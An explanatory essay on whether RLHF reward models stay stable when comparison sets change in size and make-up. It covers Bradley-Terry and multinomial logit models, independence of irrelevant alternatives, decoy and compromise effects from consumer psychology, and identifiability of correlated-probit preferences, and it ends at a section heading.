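# Whether reward models stay stable when the size and make-up of comparison sets change

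## How reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. Because nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a good poem, developers ask people to compare responses and train the reward model on this preference data, so that the responses people prefer score higher. They then use its scores in place of further human judgements, either to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses. Reward models are a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of adjusting language models toward responses that people like.

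The comparisons used to train a reward model may be quite unlike those it is later used to make. A labeller may have seen two answers at a time, while a developer may use the model to find the best of several dozen, some of them nearly identical. What the model learned in the first setting may not carry over to the second. A comparison set is the group of responses that someone chooses from or ranks in a single judgment, and K is the number of responses in it. Sets also vary in structure. A set may contain near-duplicates, or a response that is worse than another in every respect, and its responses may differ a lot in length but hardly at all in accuracy. Both size and structure can change between training and use.

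### Collecting the preferences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of learning from comparisons to language models at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked people to score responses with absolute numbers. They found that people could not give fine-grained scores consistently, so they showed labellers four responses and asked for the best. They chose four because reading the prompt takes time, and a labeller who has read it can judge four responses with little more effort than two.

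*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone now trains on pairs, each reduced to a chosen and a rejected response. The interfaces that collect these preferences are more varied. Some show two chatbot answers side by side, sometimes with a button for a tie. Anthropic used an eight-point scale for its early Claude models, and image generators can show a grid from which the user picks one picture. The pairs are also built in different ways. The UltraFeedback dataset matches a highly rated response with a poorly rated one, and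 in mathematics a developer can match a correct solution with an incorrect one without asking anyone to compare them. Pairs built in these ways have a wide gap in quality, which two samples from the same model often lack.

The labels are noisy whatever the format. When choosing among four options, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They attributed some of the disagreement to pairs of similar outputs, which were common because a single model had often produced all the options. Preference data has therefore included near-duplicates from the start.

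### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of responses A and B. The probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}},$$

where σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Put differently, the difference between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A has a reward of 0.405 and B a reward of 0, the odds are $e^{0.405}$, or about 1.5 to 1, and A wins 60% of the time.

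Training works backwards from the labellers' choices to the scores. For each labelled pair, the reward model scores both responses, the formula gives the probability of the labeller's choice, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. When A's score is 0.405 higher than B's, the loss is 0.51 if the labeller chose A and 0.92 if the labeller chose B. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. A vote for A raises the difference in scores in proportion to 0.4 (the probability the model had given to B), and a vote for B lowers it in proportion to 0.6. If 60 labellers in 100 choose A, the increases total 60 × 0.4 = 24 and the decreases total 40 × 0.6 = 24, so they cancel and the difference settles at 0.405.

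The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change it. The InstructGPT team therefore had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that answers written by their labellers scored 0 on average.

The same arithmetic explains what an attribute's weight means. Suppose A and B differ only in that A contains one more relevant fact, and A's score is 0.405 higher. Then the weight on one fact is 0.405, and adding that fact multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5. A reward model built on a neural network has no explicit weights of this kind, but one can still ask how much a given change in length or accuracy moves its score, and whether that amount would differ if the model were trained on other comparison sets.

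### From two options to K

The multinomial logit extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets. Each option's chance of being the choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(i \mid \text{set}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If we add a response C with the same reward as A, the exponentials are 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C. They sum to 4, so the shares are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding C lowers the shares of both A and B, but the odds of A to B are still 1.5 (37.5 to 25). Ziegler and colleagues fitted their reward model with this formula at K = 4.

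The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of multinomial logit choices, first of the best item in the whole set, then of the best among those left, and so on. The ranking A, C, B has probability 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.225, since A must win among three and C must then beat B. The probabilities of all the rankings that place A above B add up to 60%, the same as the probability that A beats B when only those two are compared.

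If people rank responses as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, a developer can split the rankings into pairs and still recover the right rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved this for cases where the true reward is a linear function, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Fitting whole rankings and fitting the pairs from them both converge on the true reward, though fitting whole rankings uses a large sample more efficiently. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the InstructGPT team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step solved the problem.

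Under these assumptions, the choice of K affects cost and precision but not the underlying rewards. This can fail when people's choices don't follow the formula.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the worked example, the odds of A to B stayed at 1.5 when C was added, and would have done so whatever C was. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a condition that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959. It requires that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present. The multinomial logit always satisfies IIA, because the sum in the denominator cancels when one share is divided by another, so anyone who fits this model assumes IIA. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), a survey of the economics of choice, explains that the converse also holds, in that Luce's condition implies that choice shares take this proportional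 form.

The standard counterexample involves buses, and Rodríguez's Princeton lecture notes, *The Conditional Logit Model*, give a numerical version. Half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus. Bus riders don't care about the colour. The multinomial logit fits these shares exactly, with a reward of log 2 for the train and 0 for each bus. Then the operator withdraws the blue bus. Its riders will move to the red one, so commuters will be split evenly between train and bus. The multinomial logit instead predicts two train passengers for every bus passenger, because it keeps the original ratio of train to red bus passengers.

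Any answer can be paraphrased, so text contains many near-duplicates like the red and blue buses. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that human preferences over text therefore violate IIA. In their example, a model guesses someone's favourite pet, and adding "feline" to a list of "dog" and "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". Similarly, if C is a rewording of A in the earlier example of responses A, B and C, the 60% of people who prefer A to B divide evenly between A and C, and the other 40% stay with B.

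| Options offered | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 |
| A, B and C, by the multinomial logit | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| A, B and C, where C rewords A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |

A developer who fitted a multinomial logit to the bottom row alone would give B a reward about 0.29 higher than A's, although most people prefer A. Xu and colleagues produced such a reversal in a trained reward model by increasing the number of responses per query from two to four.

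The fault comes from an assumption about how people differ. The multinomial logit follows if each person adds a private bonus to the shared reward of each option and picks the option with the highest total, where the bonuses are drawn independently for each option from a Gumbel distribution. Independence is reasonable for options that have little in common, but it fails for the two buses because a commuter who likes one likes the other equally.

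Replacing the Gumbel curve with another doesn't help if each option still contributes only an average score. McFadden illustrates this with a pony and two bicycles that differ in colour. Suppose people split evenly in every pair. Any rule that predicts choices from one average score per option must then score all three equally, and so predict that a third of people would choose each when offered all three. But half would choose the pony and a quarter each bicycle. A reward model that gives each response a single number has the same limitation. It can still rank the pony and the bicycles sensibly, but its scores can't predict the share of people choosing each option both in pairs and in threes.

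In the bus example, the odds changed because a population with mixed tastes was choosing from different options, not because any commuter's preferences changed. Psychologists have also found cases where the available options do seem to change people's preferences. In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes the one that beats it more popular, and in the compromise effect, adding an extreme option draws people to the middle one. Both effects also violate IIA, but they call for a different response because it is less clear what the reward model should learn.

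IIA has a second meaning, which can make the literature look contradictory. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports that RLHF violates IIA, while Xu and colleagues object that RLHF assumes it. Both can be right because they refer to different conditions. The paper uses the one from voting theory, which requires that a third option in the data not change the collective preference between the first two, while Xu and colleagues mean Luce's condition. A fitted Bradley-Terry model satisfies Luce's condition as long as its rewards stay fixed, but refitting it to data with an extra option may change those rewards.

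### Scoring alone and judging together

Whether extra options can affect a trained reward model's output depends on what the model takes as input. A pointwise scorer takes the prompt and one response, so other responses can't affect the score. A joint judge takes two or more responses together and returns a choice, a ranking or a set of scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys both kinds and calls a judge that takes two responses "pairwise".

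This distinction does not depend on whether the model produces text. Liu and colleagues describe a generative verifier that writes out a check of one mathematical answer and takes its score from the probability of the word "Yes", which makes it a pointwise scorer. The loss function does not determine whether a model is pointwise either. *GRAM* (2025) trains a generative model to predict which response people prefer, and its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a regularisation term. But the two quantities that the loss subtracts are both computed from the same input, so neither is necessarily a score that a response would keep if it were paired with a different one.

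A pointwise scorer scores each response separately, so adding response C during use cannot change its score for A. If such a model proves unstable, the cause must be either the comparisons it was trained on or a mismatch between its fixed scores and human choices that vary with the options. A joint judge processes the responses together, so adding C can change its score for A. This isn't always a defect, because only a joint judge could reflect human preferences that shift with the options.

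### Where the set sizes differ

Labellers mostly compare pairs of responses, and sometimes rank sets of four to nine. In use, reward models and judges often rate larger sets. In best-of-N selection, a language model produces N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model or judge rates highest. Developers also use these ratings to build new preference data, for instance by pairing the best of the N responses with the worst, so the reward model's ratings determine which pairs a later model learns from.

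During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT's training scored one response to a prompt at a time. Newer methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) sample a group of responses to the same prompt and reward each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. The training signal for a response therefore depends on the rest of the group, even if the reward model scores each response separately. In a group of A and B, the average score is about 0.20, with A 0.20 above it and B 0.20 below. Adding C, which has the same score as A, raises the average to 0.27, so A is only 0.135 above it and B is 0.27 below. (The usual version also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, a step omitted here.) The reward model's scores for A and B haven't changed, but the language model receives a weaker push toward A and a stronger one away from B.

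An instability that shows up in any of these settings could therefore have quite different origins, and evidence about one is easily taken for evidence about another. Three questions need separate answers:

- Does the format of the training comparisons, meaning their number of options and their make-up, change the reward that a model learns?
- Does a finished model's judgement of two responses change with the other options it sees?
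- Does the human preference that the model is supposed to capture itself change with the options on offer?

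## Experiments on people whose choices depend on the options offered

A reward model is supposed to capture what people prefer, which is much easier if their preferences are stable. Suppose people prefer response A to B when they see only those two, but B to A when a third is added. A reward model that gives A and B fixed scores will then be wrong in one of the two situations, however good its training data. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied such shifts in preference for about half a century, mostly with products such as cars, beer and apartments. They have found three main ways in which a third option can shift the choice between two others.

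### Similar options

In the similarity effect, as with the red and blue buses, a new option takes most of its share from the existing option it most resembles. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave an influential account of this effect in 1972, called elimination by aspects. The chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) note in *Error Theory* that elimination by aspects doesn't assume people maximise utility, yet includes the multinomial logit as a special case.

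This process explains the earlier example in which C is a rewording of A. Suppose A's distinctive feature comes up first for 60% of people and B's for 40%. C shares A's feature, so the 60% are left with both A and C and pick between them arbitrarily. A's share falls from 60% to 30% while B's stays at 40%, which violates IIA.

*The Quirks of Human Decisions*, from Exploring Economics, describes Tversky's tests of elimination by aspects on several kinds of task. The theory gave the best predictions when people chose between gambles or between college applicants, but a conventional rational-choice model did better when they only had to compare numbers of dots. So the effect of the options offered may matter most when people have to weigh several attributes against each other, as they do with most written answers.

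As with the bus riders, this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Everyone could have a fixed ranking of the three responses, with A and C next to each other.

### Dominated options

Fixed rankings do rule something out. If someone picks an option x from a large set, they rank it above everything else there, so they would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Adding options can therefore only reduce x's share or leave it alone. This condition is called regularity. In symbols, whenever every option in S is also in T,

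$$P(x \mid S) \ge P(x \mid T).$$

Regularity is weaker than IIA. The multinomial logit satisfies both, while elimination by aspects satisfies only regularity. In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet contradicted.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) contradicted it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, and described each option with two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and scored 50 for quality, and a competitor cost $2.60 and scored 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a third beer that cost $1.80 and scored 40. The first beer (the target) dominates this decoy because it is better and costs the same, but the competitor doesn't dominate it because the competitor costs more.

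Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, a result known as the attraction effect, although students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The target's share rose in 18 of the 24 cases, each time violating regularity, the principle that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one.

Those figures compare different groups of students. Huber and colleagues also had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later with the decoys removed. The effect was much smaller in this comparison. Students chose the target 56% of the time with the decoy present and 53% of the time without it. They switched between the target and the competitor 109 times, and in 63% of those switches they chose the target when the decoy was present. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

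The explanation most relevant to reward models is that an option hardly anyone wants can still affect choices by changing how much weight people give each attribute. The decoy stretches the range of quality scores from 50–70 to 40–70, so the competitor's 20-point lead now covers two-thirds of the range instead of all of it and may seem less important. If so, a more extreme decoy should have had a larger effect, but moderate and extreme decoys of this kind both added about 13 points. Decoys that instead introduced an intermediate price ($2.20 with a quality of 50) added only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

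Other explanations of the attraction effect don't assume that people change how much weight they give each attribute. People may compare options two at a time, in which case the target is certain to beat the decoy, while the competitor could lose to it and be eliminated. Or they may assume that the decoy is popular because it is on the list, and favor similar products. In *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) found support for the popularity explanation using beer, cars and televisions. They also found that the effect depended on how much people knew about the product and how similar the decoy seemed to the target. The attraction effect therefore shows that choices depend on the set of options, but it can't by itself show that people have started to care less about quality.

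### Middle options

In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it sits between two extremes. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) tested this on 372 students. He ordered five calculators so that each had more functions than the last but was more likely to need repair, and showed each student three neighbouring ones. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of repair won 48% of choices when it was in the middle and 26% when it was at one of the extremes. Across five product categories, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points by being in the middle, and the gain was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases.

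The calculator result violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). When the 16-function model was the middle option of three, people chose it at least as often as the 24-function model, but the odds of choosing it over the 24-function model fell to about 0.6 to 1 when it was at the end of the range. The result doesn't test regularity, because neither set of three contains the other.

In a cleaner test, students chose between an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in somewhat worse condition, and split evenly. Simonson showed other students the same two apartments and a third that was only 1 mile away and in worse condition still, but told them the third was unavailable. The share choosing the 6-mile apartment, now the middle option, rose to 66%. Since nobody could choose the third apartment, only seeing it could have caused the change.

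Simonson also estimated the size of both effects with a multinomial logit that controlled for how important each student said the attributes were. Dominating another option in the set added 1.17 to an option's log-odds, multiplying its odds by about 3.2. Being in the middle added 0.63, multiplying the odds by about 1.9. For comparison, the extra fact in the earlier reward example multiplied the odds by 1.5.

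His explanation was that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can justify. To test it, he told some students that their choices would go into a booklet with their names, and that the class might ask them to defend their decisions. Telling them this added a further 0.44 to the log-odds of choosing a dominating option, but did not significantly change the compromise effect. Labellers whose work is audited are in a somewhat similar position, so they might be more prone to the attraction effect than people choosing in private.

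### Side by side or one at a time

How much weight people give an attribute can also depend on whether they see an alternative. In the 1990s the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had twice as many entries as the other but a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one, those who saw the smaller, intact dictionary offered more.

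Hsee argued that few people know whether a music dictionary has a large number of entries, so they mostly ignore the number when they see one dictionary alone, but they can easily tell that a torn cover is a defect. When people see both dictionaries, they can compare the numbers of entries and give them more weight. Nowlis and Simonson reported a related pattern in 1997, in which attributes that are easy to compare, such as those given as numbers, mattered more in direct choices than in separate ratings.

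Something similar could easily happen with text. A reader who sees one summary of a report may not notice that it leaves out an important finding, but will notice if another summary includes it. When Ziegler and colleagues switched from absolute scores to a choice among four responses, they may therefore also have changed how much weight the labellers gave each attribute.

### The dispute over realistic products

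In 2014 two groups questioned whether the attraction effect exists outside simplified experiments. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) pointed out in *The Limits of Attraction* that shoppers usually choose a television by looking at the screens in a store, not by comparing two pairs of numbers for price and picture quality. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less stylised options, and could not replicate any of them. Yang and Lynn reached a similar conclusion from a separate series of experiments. According to Lang's (2026) review, *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, both groups found the effect mainly when options were abstract and numerical.

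Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that, for the effect to appear, people have to be able to see the dominance and must not already have a strong preference between the other two options. They had predicted in their original paper that the effect might weaken with more options or more attributes, because dominance would be harder to recognise. Their defence is reasonable, but they concede a good deal to the critics, because an effect that needs people to notice dominance easily may be rare in practice.

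Later experiments suggest that a decoy's effect depends less on realism than on whether the options differ in something measurable. In *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli*, Brendl et al. (2023) showed people pictures instead of numbers. The decoy helped the target when the options differed in something measurable, such as the volume of a bottle (over 4,800 people in total), but hurt it when they differed in something with no natural scale, such as colour (about 6,000 people).

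The layout of the options also seems to matter. Trueblood et al. (2013) reported in *Not Just for Consumers* that all three effects occur in perceptual judgements as well as in preferences. But in a later experiment, rectangles that had produced an attraction effect when laid out in a row produced the opposite effect when arranged in a triangle. *Pair-Wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect* proposes that the triangle makes it harder to compare the target with the decoy. If that is right, the design of a labelling interface could determine whether a decoy has any effect and in which direction.

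The influence of context also depends on how people express a preference. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, which appeared in *Management Science*, reports 22 studies of this. In three of them, some participants chose between two options while others said how much they would pay for each, and half of each group also saw a decoy. In the apartment study, the first group instead rated how likely they were to choose each option. The figures are the percentage of people who favoured the target over the competitor.

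| Options | By choice, no decoy | By choice, with decoy | By price, no decoy | By price, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, first study | 33% | 63% | 2% | 6% |
| Apartments | 52% | 73% | 81% | 77% |
| Restaurants, second study | 30% | 52% | 91% | 92% |

Decoys changed people's choices substantially but had no significant effect on the prices they named. The team attributes this to people thinking of similar goods elsewhere when they name a price, which makes the options in front of them matter less. I am cautious about the two restaurant studies because almost everyone's prices favoured the same option, which left little room for a decoy to change them. This is less of a problem in the apartment study.

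The table also shows that the form of the question matters on its own. In the first restaurant study, the target had four stars and was a 15-minute drive away, while the competitor had five stars and was 25 minutes away. With no decoy, a third of people chose the nearer restaurant, but only 2% would pay more for it. In the second study, the target was the distant five-star restaurant, which 30% chose and 91% would pay more for. Asking for a price made people give more weight to stars and less to distance, and this effect was at least as large as the decoys' effect on choices.

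Lang assessed 460 individual tests of 15 context effects from over 40 years of marketing research. Most lacked realism, mainly because the choices had no economic consequences for the people making them. The attraction and compromise effects had the strongest support, including demonstrations in real purchasing environments. It seems that both effects are real, but that their size and even their direction depend on how people see the options.

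### Models in which the weights depend on the set

A linear reward model gives response i the reward $w \cdot x_i$, where $x_i$ lists the response's attributes and w lists their weights. These weights are the same in every comparison, but several choice models let them vary between comparisons.

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that someone comparing two items looks only at the attributes that stand out. Write τ(i, j) for those attributes. Then

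$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})\Big).$$

Their rule for τ selects the t attributes on which the two items differ most. If it selects every attribute, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose response A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, B scores 2 and 3, and the weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity. When people consider both attributes, A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's and A wins 55% of the time. But the clarity scores differ more than the accuracy scores, so people who consider only one attribute will consider clarity. A's reward is then 0.8 lower and A wins 31% of the time, so the majority prefers B even though the weights haven't changed.

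Bower and Balzano illustrate the problem with an earlier experiment in which people judged the compactness of legislative districts. District A beat B every time and B beat C 67% of the time, but A beat C only 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A should beat C at least as reliably as it beats B. They report that their model predicts these district comparisons and a dataset of shoe comparisons well. The model needs someone to specify in advance which attributes will stand out. It also assumes that people have one true ranking based on all the attributes, and that pairwise comparisons distort it.

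The linear context logit, which Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson introduced in 2021, makes no such assumption about a true ranking. It works for sets of any size and lets the weights vary with the average attributes of the set, $\bar{x}_S$:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{(w + M\bar{x}_S)\cdot x_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{(w + M\bar{x}_S)\cdot x_j}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix M gives the effect of one attribute's average on its own weight or another attribute's. If M is zero, the model is the multinomial logit.

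For example, suppose the only attribute is the number of relevant facts, with a base weight of 0.6 that falls by 0.1 for each fact in the average response. If A has three facts and B has two, the average is 2.5, the weight is 0.35 and the odds of A to B are 1.42. Adding a response with seven facts raises the average to 4, which lowers the weight to 0.2 and the odds to 1.22. Tomlinson and Benson found effects of this general kind in several widely used choice datasets. The model's main limitation is that it gives two sets with the same average the same weights, even if one contains a dominated option or has a much wider spread.

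*Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (Ragain and Ugander, 2016) models choice without attributes, as if a person's attention moved between the options, going from i to j at a rate $q_{ij}$. An option's share is the long-run proportion of time spent on it. The rates stay the same in every set, and removing an option removes the moves to and from it. If the rates are Bradley-Terry probabilities, the shares are those of the multinomial logit.

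Other rates can violate regularity. In a game like rock-paper-scissors where each option beats the next 80% of the time, the loser of any pair has a 20% share. Adding the third option raises that share to a third, because the three options are symmetric. The model also satisfies uniform expansion, meaning that if every option has the same number of identical copies, each type keeps its total share.

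This protects against clones less than it appears to. If A beats B 60% of the time and we add C, an exact copy of A, without copying B, attention can move from B to either A or C. A and C then have a combined choice probability of 75%, exactly as in the multinomial logit. The model can represent some kinds of set dependence, but it doesn't fix the problem that arises when only one response has a reworded copy.

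Ragain and Ugander tested their pairwise choice Markov chain model on records of commuting and shopping trips in San Francisco. It predicted people's choice of transport significantly better than the multinomial logit, and also better than a mixed logit, which allows tastes to differ between people. Since a mixed logit can approximate any population with fixed tastes, this hints that fixed tastes may not fully explain the choices. But mixed logits are difficult to fit, so a poor fit could also explain the gap.

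### From products to text

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people's choice between two model-written responses changes when they also see other responses. Existing preference data can't easily answer this question. A labeller who ranks nine responses, for example, judges every pair with the other seven in view. To find out whether those seven affected the choice, researchers would also have to show labellers the pairs on their own.

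The similarity effect is the most likely of the three to carry over, because it only requires some responses to be nearly equivalent. The attraction effect is harder to predict, because two long answers can differ in dozens of ways and a reader may not notice that one is worse in every respect. Huber and colleagues thought that the range and spread of an attribute might have more influence in complicated choices, since people can take them in at a glance. Length would be an obvious candidate for this. Tone and style are more like bottle colour, where Brendl et al. found that decoys backfired.

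Tversky's dot-counting results suggest that the options offered don't affect answers to questions with a correct answer, but the perceptual experiments of Trueblood et al. suggest that they can. Written guidelines could help if they give labellers a standard from outside the set of options, as market prices may do for shoppers, though this is speculative.

The district experiment is perhaps the closest parallel to labelling, since people were judging a quality and not buying anything. Larger comparison sets produced more reliable data. Bower and Balzano report that the experimenters suspected this was because people use different attributes to judge different pairs. If labellers do the same, rankings of several responses could reflect more of what they care about than isolated pairs do.

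Developers would still have to decide which judgement to model. Some set-dependent choices are sensible. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish will switch to that dish once the menu includes a more expensive one, which violates regularity, although the diner's rule hasn't changed. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) review several decades of experiments and argue that many such dependencies are reasonable. Chatbot users typically see one response, while the labels come from people who saw several. An attribute that gains weight only in a side-by-side comparison may matter much less to the user.

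## What pairwise choices leave undetermined

Even if each labeller has a fixed ranking of the responses, regardless of which others are on offer, pairwise data can fail to predict what labellers would choose from a larger set. In the earlier example, adding C left A with 37.5% of choices under the multinomial logit, but with 30% if C was a rewording of A. In both cases, A and C each beat B 60% of the time and split evenly against each other, so a developer couldn't determine which outcome to expect from any number of pairwise comparisons.

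In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved that this gap is general in the correlated probit, a standard model of choice, and that choices among three options close it.

### A model of correlated tastes

The multinomial logit and the correlated probit are both random utility models, in which each person picks the option with the highest utility and utilities vary across the population. The logit's utilities vary independently across options, while the probit's follow a joint normal distribution with a mean μ for each option and a covariance matrix Σ. This matrix describes how much opinions of each option vary and which options the same people tend to like. The utilities of two rewordings of an answer would have a correlation near 1, while those of a terse answer and a chatty one might be negatively correlated.

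Since each person still has a fixed ranking, the correlated probit can reproduce the similarity effect but not the attraction effect.

The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers option i to option j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right), \qquad \sigma_{ij}^2 = \Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_{ij}$ measures how much people disagree about the gap between the two options. A pairwise share reveals only the ratio of the average gap to the disagreement. If 60% of people prefer A, A might have a small lead that most people see in much the same way, or a larger average lead about which they disagree more.

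Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that this ambiguity never goes away. With three or more options, whatever the true means and correlations are, infinitely many other combinations give exactly the same probability for every pair. (They first fix the zero point and scale of the utilities, which no choice data could reveal.)

For 100 options, the means and covariances contain 5,048 free numbers, but there are only 4,950 pairwise shares. If a developer knew the means and they all differed, the shares would determine the covariances. If the means are all equal, the shares contain no information about correlation.

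### Three even splits

When every mean is zero, half of the population prefers each option in every pair, whatever the correlations. Choices among three options do depend on the correlations. Suppose A, B and C each have a variance of 1, B is independent of the others, and A and C have correlation r. B's lead over A and its lead over C then have correlation ρ = (1 + r)/2, and the share of people who choose B from all three is

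$$P(B \text{ first}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arccos \rho}{360^\circ}.$$

If the options are independent, r is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the angle is 60°, so B's share is one third. If A and C are near-clones with r = 0.9, the angle falls to about 18° and B's share rises to 45%. A and C split the rest.

| Correlation of A and C | Every pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (near-clones) | 50–50 | 27.5% | 45% | 27.5% |
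| 0 (independent) | 50–50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −0.9 (opposed tastes) | 50–50 | 37% | 26% | 37% |

As r approaches 1, the shares approach those of McFadden's pony and two bicycles.

The problem remains when the means are unequal. Suppose A and C each beat B 60% of the time and split evenly with each other. If all three are independent, about 38% of people choose A, 24% choose B and 38% choose C when offered all three. If A and C instead have a correlation of 0.9, the shares are about 32%, 35% and 32%. B goes from least to most popular, although every pairwise share is the same.

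The range is even wider if the distributions need not be normal. If half of the population ranks the options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair again splits evenly, but nobody chooses B from the full set. When all three pairs split evenly, B's share of choices from the full set can be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

So although the multinomial logit fits the three even splits perfectly, its prediction of one-third shares comes entirely from assuming IIA. Pairwise data can sometimes show that Bradley-Terry is wrong, as the district comparisons did, but even a perfect pairwise fit is no evidence that IIA holds in larger sets.

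### Why choosing among three is enough

With three options, only the differences in utility matter, and two of them determine the third. Each person is therefore a point on a plane. Three lines through the origin, one for each pair, separate the people who prefer one option from those who prefer the other. They cut the plane into six slices, one for each possible ranking, and the share of people who give a ranking is the share of the population in its slice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use these shares to recover the means and correlations in four steps:

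1. Stretch the plane until the population forms a circular cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The lines stay straight, but the angles between them change, and these angles now contain the information about correlation.
2. Use the pairwise shares to find how far the centre of the cloud is from each line. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the centre is 0.67 standard deviations onto A's side.
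3. Use the ranking shares to find the angles. With the distances known, widening a suitably chosen wedge between two lines always increases the share of people inside it, so only one angle fits each share.
4. Undo the stretch to get the means and covariances, up to an overall scale.

Pairwise choices are enough for the second step but not for the third. With zero means, the lines cross at the centre of the cloud, and each slice's share of the population is proportional to its angle. Independent options give six slices of 60°, each with a sixth of the population. With the near-clones A and C, the two slices that rank B between them shrink to 18°, each with 5% of the population. Few people rank an unrelated response between two near-copies, so one can infer the correlation from how rare such rankings are.

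The share of people who rank A first, B second and C third can be calculated without asking labellers for full rankings. It equals the share who prefer B to C minus the share who choose B from all three, which for the near-clones is 50% − 45% = 5%. This calculation combines pairwise choices with best-of-three choices, so it assumes that people's utilities stay the same in both settings. The attraction effect would violate that assumption.

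For more than three options, the same procedure gives the means and covariances for each triple, but each triple has its own unknown scale. Two triples that share a pair, such as A, B, C and A, B, D, can be put on the same scale because opinions of the gap between A and B must vary by the same amount in both. Repeating this with other overlapping triples puts them all on a common scale.

Best-of-three data differs from pairs that match the best of N responses with a worse one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies how such pairs affect the learned reward. Reducing a choice among three to a single pair removes the information about correlation.

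### How much data the estimator needs

Real data give only estimates of the ranking shares, so Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also designed an estimator that tolerates sampling error. It takes full rankings of selected triples, estimates a small covariance matrix for each triple, and then finds the large matrix that fits these estimates most closely. For n options, the estimator needs fewer than n² triples. With 100 options, that means at most 9,800 of the 161,700 possible triples. The triples are chosen so that short chains of them link any two pairs of options, because errors accumulate along a chain.

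The number of rankings the method needs grows roughly with n²/ε², where n is the number of options and ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many rankings. A proof also shows that no method based on triples can improve much on this rate, since every pair of options has to appear in enough of the rankings.

The guarantee is much weaker for near-duplicates. The number of samples it requires also grows with $\gamma^{-24}$, where γ is the smallest share that any ranking of three options can have. γ is 16.7% for independent options and 5% for the near-clones, which makes this factor more than a trillion times larger for the near-clones. This is a worst-case bound and probably overstates how many samples are needed in practice, but it is little help for the responses where correlation matters most.

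### Tests on simulated choices, sushi, jokes and films

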